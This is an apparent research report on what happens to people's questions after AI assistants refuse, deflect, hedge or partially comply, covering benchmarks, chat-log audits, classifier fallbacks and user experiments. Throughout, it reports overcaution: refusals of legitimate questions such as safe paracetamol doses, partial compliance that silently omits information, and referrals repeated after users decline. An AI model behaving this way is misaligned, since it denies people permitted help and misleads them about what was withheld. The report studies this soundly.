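# Measuring the downstream inquiry costs of assistant refusals and deflections

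## What can happen to a question after an assistant refuses it

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline questions when an answer might help someone do harm. The training is imprecise, so assistants also turn away people whose purposes are harmless. Researchers have counted these refusals for several years, but the downstream inquiry cost of a refusal is a separate quantity. It is the damage to the person's search for an answer from the moment the reply appears. Estimating it requires finding out what the person did with the question next, and most of the things they could do happen outside the conversation.

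Suppose an adult with a toothache asks an assistant how much paracetamol is safe in a day. Britain's National Health Service publishes the answer on its page *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026. The page gives one or two 500 mg tablets per dose, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. It adds that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need less. The assistant might still refuse, perhaps because someone at risk of an overdose could ask in much the same words.

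### Where the question goes

The person may try again by rewording the question or mentioning the toothache. This sometimes gets an answer, but the assistant may also repeat its refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of chatbot failures in emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops.

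After a refusal, the person may look elsewhere, such as the leaflet in the packet, a search engine, a second assistant, or a sister who is a nurse. For a question about paracetamol dose, a good answer is easy to find online and the search may take about a minute, but it could also end at a forum post with the wrong daily limit.

If the assistant suggested a pharmacist, the person may ask one, which can be a good outcome. The NHS page itself directs unsure readers to a pharmacist or doctor, and anyone who has taken more than the leaflet allows to its urgent advice line. But a referral helps only those who follow it, and at eleven at night, when the pharmacy is shut, many may not. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper about people in distress, argues that scripted crisis referrals can feel like rejection and leave a person unsupported. It does not estimate how many people this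 affects.

The person may also give up on the question. Even then, they may still take the tablets and guess at the dose.

On any of these paths, the person may also come to believe something new, for instance that paracetamol is more dangerous than it is, that the question was improper, or that assistants are no use for health. The reason given for the refusal could matter here. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and found that most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which places the fault with the person asking. The paper suggests that the stated reason may affect whether people revise what they are doing, distrust the model or just rephrase, but this is conjecture because it studied only the replies. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested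 599 participants and found no evidence that refusals make an assistant's other answers look more carefully chosen.

Finally, the person may ask less in future. For example, they may have a question about ibuprofen a month later and not type it, and no log would record that.

People can take several of these paths in a row. Someone who retries twice, uses a search engine and then gives up will count as persistent in a study that ends with the next message, as displaced in a study that ends with the next search, and as a loss only in a study that follows them to the end.

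### Five kinds of unhelpful or guarded reply

Which path a person takes probably depends on what the assistant wrote, and "refusal" is often a loose name for several different replies.

| Reply | What it does | Example for the paracetamol question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Openly declines to answer or to do what the person asked | "I can't help with medicine doses." |
| Deflection | Turns the person to another topic, source or service instead of answering | "Let's look at ways to sleep with a toothache." |
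| Referral | A deflection that names a place to go | "A pharmacist can tell you the right dose." |
| Hedge | Attaches doubt, a caveat or a disclaimer to an answer | "Up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, but I'm not a doctor." |
| Partial compliance | Answers in general terms and leaves out specifics, without mentioning the omission | "Paracetamol is safe for most adults who take it as directed." |

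An open refusal makes clear to the person that they still lack an answer, but partial compliance may not. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced partial compliance as a category in an experiment with 480 people and describes it as creating an illusion of compliance. Participants preferred it to the open forms of refusal. However, someone who doesn't notice that a reply omits the information they asked for has no reason to look for it elsewhere, so the reply people like best could also leave the most questions unanswered. The experiment collected ratings and could not test this.

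Other researchers define these categories differently, which makes their rates hard to combine. Zheng and Hu's team use "redirection" for a response that openly declines and then offers related material, which is both a refusal and a deflection under the table's definitions. Li and colleagues use "hedge" for a phrase that softens a refusal, whereas in this report a hedge always accompanies an answer.

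### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Many published figures on refusal come from benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that researchers send to a model to score its replies. Some benchmarks target over-refusal, which is refusing a request that the assistant's own policy would allow. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that the team wrote by hand, each a single English sentence that resembles something dangerous, such as asking where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds in a garden. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that comply with everything. Members of the team read each reply and labelled it full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so a model that gave the wrong paracetamol limit would pass.

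*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing and screening of test prompts. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether each result was safe. The team tested 32 models on the resulting 80,000 prompts, using software to search the replies for common refusal phrases and GPT-4 to judge the replies to a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts. The prompts are a poor guide to what people ask. The team built them because randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals, and filled the hard subset with prompts that at least three leading models had already rejected. The refusal rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but estimating the share of real questions that an assistant refuses requires records of real use.

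The more basic limitation is that neither benchmark involves a user. Each test ends when someone labels the model's reply, so it doesn't record whether a person with a toothache would reword the question or look for the packet. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) makes this objection to refusal benchmarks in general. The labels can miss even differences that would plainly matter to a person. One model might only apologize while another gives directions to a page that has the dose, and the rules of XSTest would count both replies as full refusals because neither answers the question.

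In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 queries that sound harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and had a language model play a user who keeps talking after an unhelpful first reply. They scored 14 models against checklists averaging 18 pieces of information that the user needed. First replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. Whole conversations supplied 37.0% to 75.2% when the user clarified the purpose at some point, and 15.3% to 49.6% when the user only objected, reworded the query or briefly acknowledged the reply.

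A retry can recover much of what the first reply withheld, and explaining the purpose of the question works much better than protesting. Messages that gave this explanation raised the useful content of the next reply by about 16 percentage points relative to the model's average, while plain pushback and rewording lowered it by about 7. However, in all 14 models, more conversations crossed the researchers' threshold for harmful content after the user clarified.

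The simulation estimates what users gain by continuing the conversation after a refusal, but not how many people would continue. Its script fixes how long each user stays, from four to twelve turns, and no simulated user closes the window or opens a search engine.

### Lost, displaced and deterred inquiry

Three outcomes need separate names. Lost inquiry is a legitimate question that never gets an adequate answer because the assistant refused it. Displaced inquiry is a refused question that the person takes to another source, spending more time or getting a worse answer. Deterred inquiry is a search that the refusal stops, as the developer intended.

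Three people could receive the same refusal to the paracetamol question and respond differently. The first has a toothache and gives up. The second has a toothache and finds the NHS page. The third was thinking of an overdose and stops looking when refused. All three conversation logs would show a question and a refusal, with no further messages. With browsing records, a researcher could identify the second person, who visits another source, but could not distinguish the first from the third, because neither does anything more.

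Developers accept the first two cases to get the benefit of the third. An analyst who treats every abandoned question as a loss therefore includes that benefit among the losses, and the error grows as refusals become more effective.

Reading a refused question closely may not show whether it was legitimate, because the same words can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For their 2025 experiment, Zheng and colleagues assembled 45 queries that each fit both kinds of motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone looking for material to turn against a group of people. Any figure for the legitimate share of refused questions is therefore a judgement about the askers' purposes. Legitimate questions also include some whose refusal is not over-refusal. If a developer's policy forbids answering any question about doses,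 refusing the toothache sufferer is correct under the policy and a benchmark of over-refusal should not count it, but the question was legitimate and the person may still lose the answer.

### Counting what is lost

The expected loss is a product of four factors:

lost inquiry = questions asked × share refused × share legitimate × (chance of an adequate answer if answered − chance of an adequate answer from any source if refused)

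The share legitimate is the fraction of refused questions that are legitimate, and both chances apply only to those questions. The second, which can be called the substitution rate, covers every way of getting an answer after the refusal, including a successful retry with the same assistant.

All the numbers in this example are invented. People ask an assistant 100,000 questions. It refuses 2% of them, or 2,000, and 90% of those, or 1,800, are legitimate. If the assistant had answered, 85% of the 1,800 would have got an adequate answer. After the refusal, 65% still get one. The difference of 20 percentage points amounts to 360 lost questions.

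Holding the rest fixed and changing only the substitution rate gives:

| Substitution rate (invented) | Questions lost |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0 |
| 80% | 90 |
| 75% | 180 |
| 65% | 360 |
| 40% | 810 |
| 0% | 1,530 |

Each percentage point changes the loss by 18 questions. Moving from 65% to 75% halves the loss, as would halving the refusal rate. At 90% the loss is minus 90, because people would do better after a refusal than with the assistant's own answer. That could happen where the assistant is unreliable and a refusal leads people to ask a pharmacist.

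The substitution rate depends on how many refused people take each path and how often they succeed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% retry and three quarters of them succeed, 50% go elsewhere and 70% of them succeed, and 10% give up. The substitution rate is then 30% plus 35%, or 65%. If another 10% of refused people give up instead of going elsewhere, the rate falls to 58% and the loss rises from 360 to 486. A fairly small change in how many people quit raises the loss by about a third, so the estimate depends heavily on evidence about the later steps.

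The formula leaves out some effects of a refusal, such as delay. In the worked case, 1,170 people reach an adequate answer despite the refusal, and they add nothing to the 360. If each spent an extra five minutes, they lost 97.5 hours in total. For someone with a toothache, the delay is an annoyance, but for someone who has already taken too many tablets, it may be the main harm.

The formula also doesn't measure differences in quality among adequate answers, because it only sorts answers into adequate and inadequate. A forum post that gives the eight-tablet limit correctly but omits the warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol might count as adequate, even though the assistant could have given a better answer.

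The formula also omits questions that people never ask later because past refusals discouraged them, so an assistant could look better on this measure by putting people off asking. Suppose that discouragement reduces the number of questions from 100,000 to 99,000. The first factor falls, and the computed loss drops from 360 to about 356. If the 1,000 missing questions were all legitimate, had the same 85% chance of a good answer and were not asked elsewhere, people lost 850 adequate answers, more than twice the loss that the formula counts.

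### The outcome nobody observes

To fill in the last bracket of the formula, we would like to know whether each refused person reached an adequate answer and whether they would have reached one if the assistant had answered. Only the first can be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook passage *8.2 Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment, so nobody learns that she would have lived only one more year with the new surgery.

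In the usual notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome if the assistant refuses and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect on people who were refused is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the conversations in which the assistant refused. Y(0) is never observed in those conversations, so researchers have to estimate it from people who got an answer. This estimate is reliable only if those people and their questions were similar to the refused ones to begin with.

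Refused questions tend to be riskier than answered ones, and people who ask risky questions may behave differently whatever the assistant replies. Kireyev looked at whether people send another message. For one older model, Koala-13b, adjusting for the content of the prompts shrank the gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 percentage points to 3. The same error can enter the formula. If the 85% comes from the assistant's everyday questions and the refused ones are harder, so that their true figure is 70%, the invented loss of 360 falls to 90.

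A randomized experiment solves this by choosing at random whom to refuse. Instead of an experiment, Kireyev uses the randomness in how models generate text, which causes the same model to sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly identical prompts. Both methods produce an average across people.

In the worked case, 85% of people would succeed with an answer and 65% succeed after a refusal, a net loss of 20 points. If nobody gains from the refusal, 20% lose by it. But 15% would have got nothing adequate from the assistant, and some of them may do well because the refusal sent them to the leaflet. If all of them do, 35% lose and 15% gain. Of the 1,800 people, the number who individually lost an answer could therefore be from 360 to 630, offset by up to 270 who gained one. Even a perfect experiment on averages would not narrow that range by itself.

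### Why silence is ambiguous

Even if the comparison is sound, researchers still have to decide what happened to a person who simply stops. Search engine researchers have worked on this problem longer than anyone studying assistants. They used to count an abandoned query, one with no click and no further search, as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that someone who searches for the weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave satisfied, which they called good abandonment.

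Researchers at Google sampled queries from computers and phones in the United States, Japan and China that had no click and no further query within 24 hours. They judged that a results page could in principle have met the need behind 19% of the abandoned queries from Japanese computers and up to 55% of those from American phones. These figures are upper limits. The researchers relied on the text of the queries, some of which were ambiguous, and acknowledged that the logs did not show whether any searcher had found what they wanted.

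Better evidence comes from searches with AI-written answers on the results page. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges at Microsoft to review search sessions using video recordings. The judges rated 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 46.8% unsuccessful. Clicks were a much better sign of success, although 6.5% of clicked queries also failed. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so the split does not describe search as a whole, and the judges inferred success from behaviour without asking the searchers. Still, abandonment alone is a poor indicator of whether a search succeeded. Even a model that used scrolling, time on the page and later rewording reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.68 on abandoned queries, where guessing scores 0.5. A chat log that contains only messages provides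 less information than that model had.

Someone who goes silent after a bare refusal is less likely to be satisfied than someone who goes silent after a page of results, because a bare refusal contains no answer. They may still have got all they needed from a referral, or remembered a leaflet with the answer while reading the reply.

The comparison group poses a bigger problem because studies of chat logs often measure re-engagement, meaning whether the person sends another message in the same conversation after the assistant's reply. Someone who receives the paracetamol dose may have no reason to write again, but someone who is refused may ask again. Kireyev found that retries were the most common kind of message among people who stayed after a refusal. The measure can therefore count a refusal as continued engagement and a useful answer as a departure.

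## How often assistants refuse, and whose questions

The share of questions an assistant refuses sets an upper limit on how much inquiry its refusals can directly prevent. Audits and counts can estimate that limit, but not how many people end up without an answer.

### Refusals in everyday chats

Two public collections of chats from 2023 and 2024 give a rough refusal rate for ordinary use. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sampled thousands of turns from both and grouped the replies by similarity to find a cluster of refusals. About 2.5% of the LMSYS replies were refusals, compared with less than 1% in WildChat.

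Each sample held 1,000 turns, so 2.5% means about 25 refusals, and chance could move the figure by a percentage point either way. The method would also tend to miss partial compliance, which doesn't read like a refusal. The WildChat rate is probably the better guide to everyday questions because Chatbot Arena attracts people who are testing models. The researchers read LMSYS prompts that had led to praise for the model and found that many were attempts to make it break its rules.

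With the invented figures used earlier (90% of refused questions are legitimate, and a refusal lowers the chance of an adequate answer by 20 percentage points), a refusal rate of 2.5% would mean 450 fewer adequate answers to legitimate questions for every 100,000 questions asked, and a rate of 1% would mean 180 fewer. Both rates describe models that companies have since replaced.

Developers report over-refusal tests for newer models in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity cases in the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The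 developer selects the prompts for these tests, so they share the benchmarks' main weakness as a guide to real traffic.

### Blocks that come from a filter

People may not get answers even when a model has a low over-refusal rate, because many assistants also run classifiers. These separate automated systems check requests or replies and can block them.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, inferred the source of a refusal from its form. They attributed error messages and stock replies repeated across many different prompts to filters outside the model, and refusals with more varied wording to the model's own training. All 14 models in their audit produced refusals with varied wording. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, gave stock replies. Asking the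 same question again may be more likely to work when the refusal came from the model, because a filter is more likely to block the same words a second time.

Classifiers can complicate counts of refusals, as they do for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If its classifiers flag a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), an older, less capable model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch). The user sees a notice of the switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and said they would affect some harmless requests.

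That 5% should not go into the formula as the share refused. A session can include many requests. If every session had ten and 5% of sessions had a single fallback, only 0.5% of requests would fall back. More importantly, most people whose request falls back still get an answer. They lose something only if the older model's answer is inadequate and they find nothing better.

An average across all sessions also hides large differences between topics. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone asking about a blood test was therefore far more likely to get the older model than someone asking about a tenancy agreement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article on outside tests of the model, showed a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

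The rates have also changed quickly. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned from a suspension at the start of July with another classifier that could cause more false positives. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Both percentages are relative reductions, so the number of affected questions cannot be calculated without the starting rates.

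Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is a secondhand account of what customers wanted to do, but it suggests that fallbacks may shift some work to other companies' models.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Biology and chemistry requests now fall back to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without offering a fallback. Several other details affect what a person can do next:

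- The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the latest message, so text that the person never typed can trigger a block.
- After a fallback, the conversation stays on the older model until the person switches back. The original request can then trigger another fallback, and Anthropic advises editing it before retrying.
- Software built on Anthropic's programming interface does not switch models unless its developer has set this up. The same question could therefore get an answer in Claude's own app and none in another company's product.

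At launch, one safeguard made Fable 5 less effective on some requests without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that this was meant to hinder the development of competing models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but the weakened answers carry the same risk as partial compliance, because people may not notice that anything is missing. The current help page lists a narrow set of model-development tasks among those that visibly fall back.

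Access now depends partly on who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos. A student outside such an organization would have to use Fable for the same question.

### Political topics

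Political audits show how much exposure to refusals can depend on language and country. Noels and colleagues asked their 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. Another model compared the responses with Wikipedia summaries. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% were answers that did not match the person.

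GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these replies stated only that the model did not know the person, and others were referrals under the definitions used here. When asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, YandexGPT pointed to a page of search results.

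The researchers also looked for omissions, which they defined as facts that a model left out but at least 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look unusually open, but it had a high omission rate for those figures. The evidence is thin, since the models agreed on a criminal accusation for only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than average.

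Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. One version might concern Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two fictional cities. A model's general caution therefore cannot explain a difference in its responses to the versions.

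| Models' origin | Refused, China | Refused, foreign country | Refused, fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organize people more often (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organize in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. The experiment does not establish that Chinese regulation caused these patterns, and the US-developed models were also more cautious about China.

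When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. Deflections, such as directing the person to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would miss more of the unhelpful replies in Chinese than in English. These percentages may not apply to people who only want information, because many of the requests were for help with a petition or a statement.

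Refusal rates on a topic can also change within weeks. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly tests models on 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues. It gives a model the words "repeat after me" followed by the text of a page, and records whether the model complies. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

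Most of that difference may have little to do with politics. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those cases, both models have a refusal rate slightly over 1%. Dai and colleagues doubted that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages.

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate on abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause. Such percentages are based on small numbers, and the GPT-5 increase came from just two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The team ran some pages 100 times each to check whether the similar rise in GPT-4.1 was a fluke. GPT-4.1 refused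 "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests.

These results are good evidence that a model's behaviour changed, but few people ask an assistant to recite an encyclopedia page. GPT-5 sometimes declined to repeat a text and offered a summary instead, which might have been enough for someone with a question.

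### Who seems to be asking

Whether an assistant refuses a question may also depend on what it knows about the person asking. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native English speaker, and about 4% when there was no biography. If the same pattern holds for real users, the most inquiry would be lost among people who may have fewer other places to ask.

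That result is from a model several generations old, and researchers would need to repeat the test on current assistants to know whether the difference persists. Most people also don't introduce themselves with a biography, though an assistant that remembers earlier chats may already have similar information.

### Referrals after the person declines

Chatbots sometimes refer a person elsewhere more than once. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined each referral with a fixed line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Once the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or the user had declined ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

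Every conversation included a referral, almost always in the first reply. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 declines and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The table lists the chatbots from most to least persistent by that average.

| Chatbot | Conversations still referring after ten declines | Conversations with a new referral after the topic change | Replies to declines that offered to keep talking |
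|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 96.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13.3% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 4.7% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 100.0% |
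| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 99.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 58.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% |

How often a chatbot repeats a referral after the user declines it is, alone, a poor measure of how the conversation went. GPT-5.6 Sol usually repeated the referral and offered to keep talking, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it but almost never made that offer. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once but asked about the user's safety in every reply to a decline. After the topic changed, it recommended outside help again in about three quarters of conversations. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot repeated the referral less. The chatbots asked what was stopping the person from seeking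 outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it.

Nepal and colleagues measured how long a chatbot keeps making referrals to a scripted user, who declines in the same words whatever the chatbot writes. A real person might explain that they had called a crisis line before and found it useless, agree to call after the third suggestion, or close the window after the second. The test therefore cannot show whether repetition makes a person more likely to get help or to stop talking, and the researchers don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so people using those apps could see different behaviour.

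## Experiments in which people are refused an answer

Audits count refusals, but they use scripts and lists of prompts instead of people. In an experiment, researchers can show people the same question and vary only the reply, so any difference in reaction comes from the reply. Three teams have run experiments on how people react to refusals, and all three asked participants to rate what they had read. The results therefore cover only immediate reactions to a refusal, and any claim about what people do afterwards is an inference.

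### How an assistant words a refusal

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: baseline (a brief denial with no reason), factual, diverting and opinionated. They ran one study on requests that a model technically cannot fulfil and another on requests that policy restricts. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. A diverting reply is a deflection under the definitions used here, so people can appreciate a reply that leaves their question unanswered.

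Zheng and colleagues also varied the person's motive. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant used four chatbots and chose two topics for each from a list of five. Every topic came with a fixed question and a role to play. With each chatbot, participants played one harmless role and one malicious role. For a question about how vaccines work, the harmless role was a medical student with an assignment, and the malicious role was someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

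GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the replies in advance. Half of the participants got full answers in their harmless roles and refusals or partial compliance in their malicious ones, and the other half got the reverse. Each person saw four full answers, one bare refusal, one refusal with a reason, one refusal that offered related material, and one reply that partially complied. They rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

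The first row below gives the average rating of a full answer. The other rows give the difference from it.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (average rating) | 5.38 | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
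| Refusal with related material | −2.79 | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on every measure. Offering related material worked about as well as giving a reason, but participants found it less transparent.

Participants preferred the full answer even when they were playing a malicious role. This is limited evidence that people approve of assistants helping with harm, because the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. Someone pretending to plan an anti-vaccine speech, for example, was rating an ordinary explanation of vaccines. The researchers also could not confirm that participants stayed in role.

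Zheng and colleagues' published coefficients suggest that people with harmless motives react worse to open refusals than people with malicious ones, although the paper concluded the opposite. Its conclusion looks doubtful because the regression included a term for whether the reply suited the motive. In this design, the motive and the reply together determine that term, so the regression cannot separate its effect from theirs. Adding the coefficients together gives the predicted rating for each combination of motive and reply. By these predictions, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points in the harmless roles and 2.95 in the malicious ones, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.56 and 1.25. Only harmless purposes count towards lost inquiry, so the averages in the table probably understate how much the relevant participants disliked being refused.

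The questions may have exaggerated the reaction, because they included topics few people would expect an assistant to refuse, such as the benefits of a balanced diet, the effects of inflation and classic jokes. Participants' ratings of how well a reply matched their expectations predicted their satisfaction far better than the assigned motive did. But participants rated both in the same short survey, so the two ratings may partly reflect one overall impression.

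### Refusals compared with false answers

The refusals in that experiment represented safety refusals. Nahar and colleagues instead studied a system that refuses because it cannot determine the answer. A person who receives such a refusal has no reason to feel accused, but still lacks an answer.

Their 599 participants, also recruited in the United States through Prolific, each saw 18 questions with replies. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and included whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you swallow gum. One group saw nine correct answers and nine hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. Two groups saw two refusals and another two saw four, with the remaining replies split equally between correct and false answers. At each refusal rate, one group saw only a sentence such as "I'm unable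 to answer that question." The other also saw a reason for the refusal, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

Average satisfaction, on a five-point scale, was:

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
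| Four refusals, with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants in every group were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. They rated the correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy and the false ones at about 3.1. The lower rating suggests that they had doubts about the false answers, but it doesn't show that they knowingly preferred a falsehood, because nobody had told them that some answers were false. The survey asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and a refusal doesn't contain one, so some of the gap in satisfaction comes from the wording.

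Opinion was much more even when Nahar and colleagues asked about the choice in general terms. Participants gave an average of 3.03 out of 5 to the statement that they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none. Surveys of general preferences could therefore fail to measure how strongly people react to a particular refusal.

Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction with the refusal by 0.68 points among people who saw two refusals, and by 0.18 points, small enough to be chance, among those who saw four. People who saw two explained refusals were still less satisfied on average across all 18 replies (3.21) than people who saw no refusals (3.38), although half of the answers in the no-refusal group were false.

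The team also measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, using six items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap between ratings of individual answers and refusals was almost the same for high scorers as for everyone else. But when judging each system as a whole, people one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did, while people with average or low scores showed no clear preference. High scorers were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for low scorers.

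In earlier psychological research, people with a high need for closure tended to consult less information before deciding. If the same is true when they use assistants, they might be especially likely to accept the first definite answer they find after a refusal. Nahar and colleagues did not let participants look for an answer after a refusal, so this remains a guess.

Refusals did not make the system's other answers more credible. Participants' accuracy ratings, for both correct and false answers, were about the same whether the system refused zero, two or four times. Doubt expressed in an answer can lower people's confidence in that answer, but participants did not treat a refusal on one question as information about the next.

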